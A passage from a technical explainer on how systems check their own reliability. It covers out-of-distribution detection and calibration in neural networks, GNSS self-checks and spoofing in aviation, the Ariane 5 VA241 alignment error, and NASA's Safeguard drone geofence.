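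Cloud can still make some recent models' confidence unreliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images and reported a calibration error of 0.400 for one group under fairly heavy cloud, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by 40 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling left the error at 0.403 because engineers had set its constant using only clear images. Ensembles helped only partly.

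### Whether a detector can learn what it has never seen

Engineers can also build a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, an approach called *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*. This is difficult because the detector usually has only familiar examples to learn from. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when this can succeed in principle.

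The set-up has two sources of inputs, one normal and one unfamiliar. The learner receives samples only from the normal source and picks a rule from a set, such as all networks of a given size. Detection is *learnable* if a single learning method, given enough samples, gets as close as desired to the best rule in the set for every pair of sources under consideration.

If the sources of normal and unfamiliar inputs can be anything, detecting the unfamiliar ones is not learnable for any non-trivial set of rules, because the two sources can overlap. Suppose light haze occurs both within a car's operating bounds and outside them. The best decision about a hazy image depends on how often such images come from each source, and that can't be learned from samples of the normal source alone.

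Detection can remain unlearnable even if the sources never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this under three assumptions:

- for every possible input, at least one rule in the set would flag it;
- the set has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is;
- there is no limit to the number of different inputs that a rule in the set can accept as normal.

They proved a sharper result for fully connected ReLU networks and for detectors that apply a cutoff to their softmax confidence. If the sources don't overlap, some such network makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. (This also assumes that confusing two normal classes is penalized no more heavily than wrongly flagging a normal input.) Digital images technically meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about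 10^7,398 possible images. The theorem therefore allows for success with a large enough network, but it doesn't guarantee that a realistic training set would be big enough.

If the two sources are a minimum distance apart, however, a detector can succeed under suitable conditions by measuring how far a new input is from its nearest training examples. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the analysis to a second measure of success and again concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

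Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic, partly because the usual definition of learnability requires a single sample size to be enough for every pair of sources. If the sample size may vary with the pair, detection becomes possible whenever the sources are a fixed distance apart, or when they don't overlap and one of them varies smoothly. A lack of overlap alone is still not enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and test sets have properties like these.

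Fog doesn't fit the helpful cases well because it thickens gradually, leaving no gap between haze that a car can handle and haze that it can't.

### Detection scores in 2025 and 2026

A detector's *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it lets through. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate. Researchers often summarise the whole trade-off with the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector ranks a random normal input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

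The tests use one set of images as normal and others as unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) separates *near-OOD* images, which resemble the normal ones but belong to new classes, from *far-OOD* images, which have very different content. For a network trained on images of animals and vehicles, pictures of house numbers are far-OOD.

*AOE* (2026) gives figures for the simplest detector, a cutoff on softmax confidence, on the standard benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). On near-OOD images, the AUROC was 88% for a CIFAR-10 network and 80% for a CIFAR-100 network, and the FPR95 was 48% and 55%, respectively. Papers differ on which group of images they call "positive". An FPR95 of 48% could therefore mean that a detector tuned to catch 95% of unfamiliar images also flags 48% of normal ones, or that one tuned to accept 95% of normal images misses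 48% of unfamiliar ones, and either error rate would be too high for a car.

Newer methods have improved on the softmax cutoff, but not by a wide margin. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 83.6% and an FPR95 of 47.4% with CIFAR-100, apparently on far-OOD images, compared with 77.8% and 58.7% for the softmax cutoff. The only method that beat it in that comparison came last on near-OOD images.

Such reversals are common. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changes from one kind of normal image to another, and that 93.7% to 99.3% of the supposedly unfamiliar images in older ImageNet tests passed a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet. The tests are partly at fault, since an image with an unfamiliar label can still look much like the familiar images. Another weakness, according to *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), is that some researchers tune a detector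 on images from the same unfamiliar datasets that they later test it on. The paper's remedy is to hold out whole datasets, which is closer to what a car faces on the road.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for these uneven results. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. A detector that measured how far each image lay from the network's known classes got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. With ImageNet networks, they improved the same detector by more than ten points on average by keeping only the features that best separated the normal images from one unfamiliar set. In the example they examined, features chosen for one unfamiliar set worsened detection of others.

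They conclude that the whole approach is flawed and that larger models, ensembles and training on outliers won't fix it. This seems too strong in practice, since detectors catch many unfamiliar images. But a good score on one kind of unfamiliar image is weak evidence that a detector will do well on another.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting a breach of operating bounds. A carmaker may train its networks on foggy drives without approving the car for fog, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag the fog. The same detector might flag a carnival float on a dry, approved road.

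### 180 false alarms an hour

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% raises so many false alarms when it runs continuously that no driver would keep paying attention to them. If it checks the cameras once a second, it makes 3,600 checks an hour and raises 3,600 × 0.05 = 180 false alarms, or one every 20 seconds. If the car leaves its bounds once in 1,000 hours, as in the invented example at the start, there are 180,000 false alarms for each real exit.

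Designers therefore loosen the threshold, and the detector misses more real exits. The next table estimates how many exits a detector would miss if its AUROC were 88%, the figure for the softmax cutoff on CIFAR-10. It assumes that the scores of normal and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms an hour | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 49% |
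| 1% | 36 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 92% |
| 0.028% | 1 | 96% |
| 0.0028% | 0.1 (one in ten hours) | 99% |

Real scores won't follow the curves exactly, especially at the extremes, but the direction is clear. If the detector is set to give one false alarm every ten hours, a rate a driver might tolerate, it is nearly useless on any single image.

A designer can reduce false alarms somewhat by requiring several flags in a row. Errors in successive seconds are correlated, because a strange-looking tunnel stays strange for its whole length. Three consecutive false flags would therefore occur more often than the 0.05³ × 3,600 = 0.45 times an hour expected from independent errors at 5% each. Waiting for the third flag also takes two of the 3.6 seconds' notice that a driver needs at 30 m/s.

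### Ensembles, abstention, conformal prediction and physical checks

Ensembles have the best record of these remedies. They rely on separate networks giving different answers to unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the combined confidence. But networks trained on the same images can all give the same wrong answer. Ten networks need about ten times the computing of one, although Ovadia and colleagues found that five gave most of the benefit.

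Under *abstention*, a system declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. This assumes that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, which can fail to hold on unfamiliar inputs. It also assumes that there is a safe alternative to answering. A hospital can pass an uncertain scan to a doctor, but a car at motorway speed has to keep steering while it hands over control or stops.

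*Conformal prediction* gives a mathematical guarantee about the false-alarm rate. Engineers set aside normal examples, use the network to score how unusual each one is, and compare each new input's score with theirs. If the system flags only images that score higher than 95% of the examples, about 5% of normal images will cause false alarms, regardless of the network used. At one image per second, that is about 180 false alarms an hour. The guarantee assumes that new normal inputs come from the same source as the examples, and it doesn't ensure that the system will flag unfamiliar conditions such as fog. To guarantee a rate as low as one false alarm in ten hours, engineers would need about 36,000 separate examples.

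A related method produces a list of possible labels that contains the right one 95% of the time. This rate is an average over familiar conditions and is no longer guaranteed when conditions change.

Physical checks measure the conditions directly, so they don't depend on whether the input is familiar. In even fog, the difference in brightness between a white lane marking and the tarmac shrinks by the same fraction with every metre. If the difference is half as large at 40 metres as at 20, it halves every 20 metres and falls to 5% of its true value, a common limit for visibility, at about 86 metres. A car at 30 m/s that needs 109 metres to stop is therefore going too fast, and it can calculate this without any training examples of fog. The calculation assumes that the fog is even and the markings are equally white. It can also miss a dirty lens, which may reduce the difference by the same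 fraction at every distance and so leave the ratio between the two measurements unchanged.

Another warning sign is disagreement between sensors, such as the camera and radar in older Teslas. Relying on it assumes that the sensors usually agree in good conditions and fail for different reasons. Disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the car still needs a fallback that is safe whichever one is wrong.

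## Satellite navigation checked by the receiver and checked from the ground

Global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is the general name for the American GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts. A GNSS receiver can check its own position by comparing signals from more satellites than it needs, and it warns the crew if they disagree. This works well when one satellite is faulty, but it can fail completely when all the signals are false in a consistent way. Airliners near conflict zones now regularly receive false signals.

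### A position and how far to trust it

Pilots need to know where an aircraft is and how wrong that position could be. An error of 500 metres matters little over open ocean, but in cloud over a mountain valley it could put the aircraft into a hillside. The symbol on the cockpit map looks equally precise in both places, so the navigation system must supply a separate bound on the error.

*Area navigation* (RNAV) lets an aircraft fly any path between points on a map, instead of going from one radio beacon to the next. *Required navigation performance* (RNP) is area navigation in which equipment on board must also monitor whether the aircraft is navigating accurately enough and alert the crew if it isn't. RNAV 1 and RNP 1 both require an aircraft to stay within one nautical mile (1.85 km) of its planned path for at least 95% of the flight. On an RNAV 1 route, planners usually count on controllers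 with radar to notice an aircraft that strays. RNP 1 partly replaces this external check with self-assessment, relying more on the aircraft's own monitoring, so it can be used where no radar reaches.

### How the receiver tests its satellites

*Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM) is the standard self-check. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, and an error of one microsecond adds 300 metres to every distance. The receiver therefore has to solve for its clock error as well as its three coordinates, which makes four unknowns.

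It starts from a rough guess at these and takes the difference between each measured distance and the distance that the guess predicts. The differences follow the equation

y = Hx + e

Here y is the list of differences, one per satellite, and x holds the four corrections to the guess. H is a table with one row per satellite, which gives the effect on that satellite's distance of each metre of movement or clock error. The last term, e, holds the measurement errors. The check has three steps:

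1. **Fit.** The receiver finds the corrections that make the sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible: x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy.
2. **Residual.** It subtracts the distances that the fit predicts from the ones it measured: r = y − Hx̂.
3. **Test.** It adds up the squares of the residuals, divides by σ² (the variance of a normal measurement error), and raises an alert if the result is above a threshold.

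The formulas treat all satellites as equally accurate, but signals from satellites low in the sky are usually noisier. *GPS Easy Suite II* (Borre, 2009) rescales the measurements so that each has an error variance of one.

Designers choose the threshold from the false-alarm rate they can accept. When there is no fault and normal errors follow a bell curve, the test value for n satellites follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom, so designers can calculate how often it will exceed a given threshold by chance. They have no such formula for a neural network's confidence.

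A case with one unknown shows how the test works. Suppose three instruments each measure a car's distance along a straight road, with a typical error of 5 metres. H is then a column of three ones, and the least-squares fit is simply the average. The readings are 1,000, 1,000 and 1,030 metres, so the average is 1,010 and the residuals are −10, −10 and 20. The test value is

(100 + 100 + 400) ÷ 25 = 24

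A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm per thousand tests, so a value of 24 raises an alert. The system can then find the faulty instrument by leaving out each one in turn. Only the two that read 1,000 agree, so the third must be wrong. With just two instruments, reading 1,000 and 1,030, the system could detect the disagreement but not tell which reading to discard.

One unknown takes one measurement to solve, two to detect a fault and three to exclude it. A satellite receiver has four unknowns, so it needs four, five and six measurements respectively. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* confirms these numbers for a single faulty satellite. With only four satellites, the solution fits the measurements exactly even when they are wrong, so the residual is always zero. With five, the residual can reveal a fault, but a fault in any satellite moves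 it along the same line, so it doesn't identify the faulty one. With six, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and test the other five to find the faulty one.

A single constellation usually provides five to ten usable satellites, whereas all the constellations together would provide 25 to 35. The extra satellites make the test much more sensitive, though they also raise the chance that at least one is faulty.

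### Protection level and time to alert

A small fault can pass the test without causing an alert. If one of the three instruments on the road is wrong by 22 metres and the others are exact, the test value is 12.9, just below the threshold, and the average is off by 7.3 metres. The receiver considers a fault in each satellite in turn, works out the worst position error that an undetected fault could cause, and adds a margin for ordinary errors. The result is the *protection level*, a distance that the true error should almost never exceed without an alert. A typical requirement allows one such failure in ten million flight hours.

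The receiver compares the protection level with an *alert limit*, the largest error acceptable for the current phase of flight. The limit is commonly two nautical miles en route and 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) on a basic approach to an airport. If the protection level is larger than the limit, the crew can't rely on the position for that phase, even if it is correct.

*Time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error passing the alert limit and the warning. International standards allow five minutes on some en-route flights but only ten seconds on a basic approach. An airliner on approach covers about 700 metres in those ten seconds.

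In standard RAIM, the protection level depends on where the satellites are and on the errors that designers assume, not on how well the current measurements agree. Designers assume, for example, that at most one satellite is faulty at a time.

### False signals that agree with each other

*Jamming* drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, and *spoofing* replaces them with imitations. When a jammer blocks the signals, the receiver usually loses its position and the crew can tell. Spoofing can give them a false position that looks normal.

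Suppose a spoofer wants to shift an aircraft's calculated position by d. It has to add Hd to the measurements, meaning that it changes each satellite's distance by exactly the amount that a real movement of d would produce. The measurements become

y + Hd = H(x + d) + e

The fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + d, and the new residual is

(y + Hd) − H(x̂ + d) = y − Hx̂

This is identical to the old residual, so the test value doesn't change and the check passes if it would have passed before, no matter how large d is. Adding satellites or lowering the threshold makes no difference as long as the spoofer imitates every satellite the receiver uses. On the straight road, readings of 998, 1,001 and 1,004 metres have residuals of −3, 0 and 3. Adding 500 metres to each reading moves the average to 1,501 and leaves the residuals unchanged.

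For a shift of many kilometres, the directions to the satellites change slightly, so H is not quite constant. This doesn't help the receiver, because a transmitter can calculate the signals that would arrive at the false location, and these will fit together there as well as real ones would.

Real spoofing often leaves a receiver tracking a mixture of false and real signals. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) definition, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), covers a receiver that tracks false signals "in combination with or instead of" real ones. A mixture is likely to produce large residuals, and RAIM can then raise an alert. This is presumably why FAA slides (2016) call RAIM "only partially effective" against spoofing and warn that a false position may reach cockpit displays and air traffic control without any flag.

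Excluding the outlier can make the result worse when only some of the readings are spoofed. If spoofing makes three instruments on the road read 1,500 metres while a fourth correctly reads 1,000, the test detects the disagreement. But excluding the fourth makes the other three agree perfectly, so the system discards the only correct reading.

Consistent errors can also arise without an attacker. Each constellation's operators need data on the Earth's orientation to state where their satellites are. If that data is wrong, every stated satellite position is rotated by the same amount, and so is the position a receiver calculates from them. *New Advanced RAIM Improved Availability* treats this as a particular concern and detects it by using two independent constellations. This works because the two sets of operators are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. It gives much less protection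 against a transmitter that imitates both constellations.

### Two inertial units with the same wrong setting

Ariane 5 flight VA241 had the same flaw in a system that didn't depend on satellite signals. The rocket took off from French Guiana on 25 January 2018 carrying two communications satellites, SES-14 and Al Yah 3. The rocket had two inertial units, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to track motion from a known starting direction. If one unit had drifted, comparing it with the other could have revealed the problem.

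An independent inquiry found that both units had been aligned using the same wrong azimuth (compass direction). According to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), this mission needed 70°, but both units received 90°, the usual value for launches of this kind. The rocket flew 20° too far south from the first seconds. In the notation used for satellites, H is a column of two ones and d is 20°, so the difference between the units stays at zero.

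According to Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018), the unusual setting was necessary because the rocket had to release one of its satellites, Al Yah 3, at a right angle to its direction of travel, and without the correction one of the gyroscopes would have passed its null position. Standard quality checks missed the error because engineers rarely changed this setting.

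Arianespace (2018), the launch company, traced the error to the specifications for the two units, so a technician who checked the units against them would probably have found a match. Engineers run each flight on a simulator before launch, but ESA acknowledged that this test leaves out a few parameters. The inquiry recommended better end-to-end verification of mission-specific values, which would mean comparing the setting with the intended flight path instead of with another copy of the same number.

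An independent measurement on the ground, displayed at CNES, the French space agency, showed the rocket's track veering south of the planned line. The rocket passed close to the town of Kourou, and nobody tried to destroy it. Launch safety limits normally protect people on the ground rather than the mission, and destroying a rocket scatters debris, so there can be good reasons to let one fly off course. ESA's summary of the inquiry covers the incorrect setting but doesn't explain the decision not to destroy the rocket. Seradata reported that this decision remained a local concern.

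Later in the flight, ground controllers lost contact because tracking equipment at Natal in Brazil and on Ascension Island was pointing at the planned path. For most of the flight nobody knew where the rocket was, until signals showed that the satellites had reached orbit. Although the antennas were physically separate from the rocket, they could track it only if it stayed on course.

The orbit was tilted at 20.6° to the equator instead of 3°. Both satellites could correct this with their own engines, though SES-14 needed about four weeks longer than the planned six months to reach its final orbit, according to SpaceNews.

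### Ground stations that check the satellites

A *satellite-based augmentation system*, such as the American Wide Area Augmentation System or Europe's EGNOS, gives aircraft an outside check on GPS. Ground stations at precisely surveyed points receive signals from the same satellites as the aircraft. A central facility compares their measurements with the distances expected from the surveyed positions, calculates corrections, and issues a warning if a satellite is unfit to use. Satellites in fixed positions above the equator relay these messages to aircraft. For the most demanding approaches that use the system, the warning has to arrive within about six seconds.

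A ground station can detect faults in the satellites themselves that an aircraft's receiver can't, because the station's position has already been surveyed. The receiver has to estimate its own position from the measurements, so it can't distinguish a consistent error from real movement. If errors in a whole constellation shift the station's calculated position by 500 metres, the shift is obvious because the station hasn't moved.

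Ground stations measure only the signals that arrive at their own antennas, which may be hundreds of kilometres from the aircraft. If a spoofer's signal reaches the aircraft but no station, the ground measurements look normal and the system reports the satellites as healthy. The report is correct, but the aircraft's receiver is no longer using those satellites' signals.

Altitude widens this gap. Radio signals at these frequencies travel roughly in straight lines, so an aircraft at 10,000 metres can receive signals from a transmitter on the ground about 400 km away. Two antennas ten metres above flat ground lose contact at about 26 km. One transmitter can therefore affect aircraft over a large area without reaching any ground station. Jamming can also block the augmentation messages, because they arrive by a similar radio signal.

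### Aircraft that broadcast their own position

Air traffic controllers increasingly rely on positions that aircraft report themselves. Under *Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast* (ADS-B), an aircraft transmits its GNSS position about twice a second to ground stations and nearby aircraft. The system is called "dependent" because the information comes from the aircraft's own navigation equipment. In Australia, GNSS is the sole source for aircraft position reporting, according to *Recognising, mitigating and adapting to GNSS interference (jamming or spoofing)*, guidance from the country's regulator, CASA. Any false position shown in the cockpit therefore also appears on the controller's screen.

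ADS-B messages also contain codes for the quality of the position. IATA, the airlines' trade association, wants air traffic systems to monitor these codes and alert controllers when they drop sharply (*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment*, 2026). This should be effective against jamming, but it is weaker against spoofing because one of the codes normally comes from the receiver's own protection level, which can stay small when false signals are consistent.

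Radar measures an aircraft's position without relying on the position the aircraft reports. The radar used for most air traffic control sends a signal to the aircraft, times the reply to find the distance, and takes the direction from its rotating antenna. An error of 0.1° in direction shifts the measured position of an aircraft 200 km away by about 350 metres, so radar can expose a reported position that is wrong by several kilometres but not one that is wrong by 100 metres.

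*Multilateration* uses several ground stations to time the arrival of the same transmission from an aircraft. For any two stations,

difference in distance = speed of light × difference in arrival time

Suppose an aircraft reports a position midway between two stations, but its signal reaches one of them 100 microseconds before the other. The aircraft must be 30 km closer to that station than to the other, so the report is false. One time difference places the aircraft somewhere on a curve, and more stations narrow the curve to a point. The method can use the ADS-B transmission because it relies on the signal's arrival times, not the position in the message.

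The stations need clocks that agree to within a small fraction of a microsecond, and some systems get the time from GNSS. Interference near those stations could disrupt both the aircraft's navigation and the check on it. Operators can avoid this common-cause failure by synchronising the stations with a reference transmitter at a surveyed point. Neither radar nor multilateration covers most of the open ocean, so controllers there rely almost entirely on the aircraft's own reports.

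### Alarms that use the same false position

Spoofing can also affect the cockpit alarm meant to protect the crew from navigation errors. The basic functions of a *terrain awareness and warning system* use a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground, but the system's forward-looking function compares the aircraft's GNSS position with a terrain map. A false position can therefore trigger a warning to pull up when the aircraft is safely at altitude, or prevent one when a mountain is ahead.

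In its 2016 slides, the FAA listed ground proximity warnings and collision avoidance among the systems that reduce the danger from spoofing, but warned that operators might not realise how much of their equipment used GPS. IATA now lists the loss of both systems, and false terrain warnings, among the possible effects of interference. In later slides, the FAA added that pilots may be unable to identify a false signal or stop the aircraft from using it.

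Repeated false alarms weaken pilots' response to real ones. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, quotes Ron Hay, president of an international federation of pilots' associations, who fears that false terrain warnings are becoming normal. One pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes silence the false alarms by switching the terrain warning off. Crews who do this also lose the warning of real terrain.

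Interference has contributed to at least one fatal accident. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny in Russia, where fog made it hard to land with radio beacons. The crew turned back after two failed landing attempts. The aircraft then lost its primary controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president later said that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near it. Benoit Figuet, who runs a service that tracks GPS interference, told Hunt that the interference had kept the crew from landing where they were supposed to, though it wasn't the primary cause.

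The evidence linking GPS interference to a more recent accident is much weaker. FlightSafety International's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* notes that the US military was jamming GPS in the area when a King Air crashed on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026. The preliminary accident report does not establish whether the jamming contributed.

### Jamming and spoofing in 2025 and 2026

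Figuet estimates that GPS interference affects around 900 flights a day. IATA uses recorded data from airlines to count how often aircraft lose GPS. *Janvārī ievērojami sarucis GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā* (2026), from the Latvian news site Jauns.lv, gives the state air traffic company's count of GPS interference cases in Latvian airspace.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | GPS disruptions in Latvian airspace |
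|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |

IATA's loss rate hardly rose in 2025, but it is a poor measure of spoofing, since a receiver that locks on to false signals may never record a loss. IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing in this data. In its separate collection of incident reports, jamming incidents grew by 67% and spoofing incidents by 193% between 2023 and 2025, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Some of that growth could come from crews who have learned to recognise spoofing, and the reports still omit any case that nobody noticed.

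Finland's transport agency received 421 reports in January and February 2026, about seven a day, compared with fewer than five a day in 2025, when it received 1,704 in total. Nearby Latvia, however, recorded 73 disruptions in January, down from 176 a year earlier. Two months are too few to show a trend.

The effects often continue after an aircraft leaves the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that a significant number of receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner flying at 900 km/h covers 450 km in 30 minutes.

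### What regulators now advise

Regulators mainly advise comparing the GNSS position with something that a spoofer doesn't control. The FAA's manual for pilots suggests routine checks against VOR and DME, ground beacons that give an aircraft's direction and distance. The false signals don't shift the beacon measurements, so a large enough d produces a visible disagreement.

A majority vote among instruments can give the wrong answer if several of them rely on the same false signals. Some aircraft, for example, use GPS to correct the inertial unit, and if this happens during spoofing, the unit is no longer a good independent source. IATA advises crews to confirm their position with air traffic control, which can check it by radar where available, before they start troubleshooting.

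According to Ryan's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the FAA's March 2026 update advises pilots to use an independent source of time and to favour ground-based approaches after suspected spoofing, even once they have left the area. Crews should report interference to controllers as it happens and file a written report after landing. Franklin's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), written for the European regulator EASA, notes that a crew may not know at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects everyone nearby. Reports from several aircraft can show which it is when one receiver's self-check can't.

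European guidance has also changed. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) followed a letter from 13 countries asking for immediate action. In July, EASA (2026) updated its safety bulletin with standard wording for pilots and controllers and material on electronic flight bags, the tablets that carry charts and flight documents. The bulletin's recommendations are not mandatory. ICAO (2026), the UN aviation agency, has prepared reporting and coordination procedures for Asia and the Pacific. They were awaiting endorsement in August.

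IATA recommends that controllers use a ground system that compares an aircraft's altitude with the minimum safe altitude for the area. The altitude comes from air pressure, so spoofing doesn't affect it. But the system also has to determine which terrain the aircraft is over, and for that it would need radar or multilateration rather than the position in the ADS-B message.

Monitoring of the interference itself is less developed in the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the FAA has no continuous real-time detection and can investigate only after someone reports a problem. FAA officials blamed budget constraints. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) describes a 2022 event near Dallas that delayed more than 230 departures, and makes nine recommendations. It also calls interference at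 Denver in 2022 an attack, but NBAA (2026), the business aviation association, lists it as unintentional interference from an unauthorised transmitter.

This advice assumes that the older equipment still works. Airports and governments can save money by removing beacons that few aircraft use on a normal day, but IATA asks them to keep a minimum network, particularly the instrument landing systems that guide aircraft to a runway by radio. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing equipment.

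## Drone geofences in the autopilot, in a separate unit, and withdrawn

In most commercial drones the geofence is part of the autopilot, the software that flies the aircraft. The geofence can stop a pilot who strays towards an airport, but it is unreliable when the autopilot fails.

### A fence inside the autopilot

The Chinese manufacturer DJI built one of the best-known geofences. According to Fortune (2015), DJI's drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user through an app and would not enter restricted airspace. This kind of fence costs little to add because the drone already carries the GPS receiver and computer it needs.

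That sharing is also its weakness. In a 2018 NASA paper, *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues note that such geofences typically use the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. Bad data in the geofence can also make the autopilot misbehave. Buildings that block or reflect satellite signals can cause errors in both at once.

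The US Navy had a broadly similar failure on 2 August 2010 with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 1,430 kg. According to FlightGlobal, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off. Its program should have brought it straight back to base, but it flew about 37 km in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington. It was about 64 km from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

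The Navy blamed a software anomaly. Operators regained control by switching to another ground station, which IEEE Spectrum reports took about 30 minutes. The return program failed, not a geofence, but a geofence in the same software could easily have failed with it.

### A simple unit that constrains a complex one

NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard, a geofence unit separate from the autopilot. It follows the *simplex architecture*, in which a simple, thoroughly verified unit constrains a complex system that is much harder to verify. The autopilot can remain complicated and cheap, while engineers concentrate on the small unit. That unit must detect when the drone is about to leave its permitted area and be able to stop it without the autopilot's help.

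*SAFEGUARD*, the 2016 paper by Dill, Young and Hayhurst that introduced the design, bases it on two assertions. The first is that losing a drone is not in itself a safety catastrophe, because nobody is on board. The second is that regulators can relax many of the safety requirements for the rest of the aircraft if it stays over an area where a crash would harm nobody. Under these assumptions, cutting the power over an empty field is an acceptable fallback, whereas a driverless car on a motorway has no equally simple option.

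Safeguard has its own processor, battery, satellite receiver, altimeter and inertial sensors. It needs no data from the rest of the drone during flight. Its outputs pass through optical links that prevent electrical signals from travelling back into the unit.

Two of those outputs control what happens at a boundary. One sends a warning, usually to the autopilot, which can then turn or stop the drone. The other triggers a separate mechanism that ends the flight, for example by cutting a battery cable. Both start in the "violation" state and change to "compliant" only when Safeguard has enough evidence that the drone is within its limits. A drone wired this way can't take off if someone forgets to load the boundaries.

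### Three boundaries for each zone

Before a flight, the operator loads one *stay-in* region and any number of *stay-out* regions. Each is a polygon with a minimum and maximum altitude. A farmer's drone might have a field as its stay-in region, with the farmhouse as a stay-out region inside it.

Safeguard uses two methods to test whether the drone is inside a polygon. In *ray casting*, it draws a straight line outwards from the drone and counts how many of the polygon's edges the line crosses. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. The *winding number* method counts how many times the polygon's outline goes around the drone, which is zero if the drone is outside. Using both methods gives some protection against a mistake in either one, though both rely on the same position and polygon.

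Detecting that a drone has already left its area would be too late, so Safeguard uses three boundaries for each region:

- The **hard boundary** is the edge of the polygon, which the drone must never cross.
- The **terminate boundary** lies a distance ε (epsilon) from the hard boundary, on the permitted side. ε is the farthest the drone could travel after its power is cut.
- The **warning boundary** lies at a distance ρ × ε from the hard boundary, where ρ (rho) is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses.

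The hard boundary stays fixed during the flight, but the other two move as the drone's speed and height change, because a faster, higher drone travels farther as it falls.

### Calculating the distances

Suppose a drone is flying level at 15 m/s, 50 metres above the ground. Without drag or wind, it keeps its forward speed until it lands:

fall time = √(2 × height ÷ gravity) = √(2 × 50 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 3.2 s

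ε = speed × fall time = 15 × 3.19 ≈ 48 m

With ρ = 1.5, the warning comes 1.5 × 48 = 72 metres from the hard boundary. The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds and heights.

| Speed | Height | ε (power cut) | Warning distance, ρ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 30 m | 12 m | 19 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 37 m | 56 m |
| 15 m/s | 50 m | 48 m | 72 m |
| 15 m/s | 100 m | 68 m | 102 m |

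In the 15 m/s, 50-metre case, the drone has 24 metres between the warning and the power cut, or 1.6 seconds at constant speed. Because ε shrinks as the drone slows down, a deceleration of about 1.8 m/s² is enough to keep it from reaching the terminate boundary if the autopilot brakes immediately. If the autopilot takes a second to respond, the drone needs to decelerate at about 2.6 m/s². A larger ρ allows a slower response but leaves less room to fly without warnings.

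Position error increases the distance needed. If the measured position could be wrong by 5 metres, a drone that appears to be 48 metres from the hard boundary may be only 43 metres from it, and would land 5 metres outside if the unit cut the power then. The unit therefore has to cut the power at a measured distance of 53 metres. If ρ multiplies the whole distance, the warning distance increases from 72 to about 79 metres.

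This can make a small site unusable. In a square field 100 metres across, a terminate distance of 48 metres leaves a square only 4 metres wide in the middle, and adding 5 metres for position error leaves nothing. Flying slower and lower, at 5 m/s and a height of 30 metres, leaves a usable square about 65 metres wide, even with the position error included.

A fixed margin works only if the position error stays within it. The false satellite signals that affect airliners can shift the calculated position by kilometres, which is more than any practical margin would cover.

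### Wind and the two deliberate crashes

NASA needed real data on falling drones. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes two test flights in which Safeguard cut the motor power. The tests were preparation for a drone competition that NASA later postponed.

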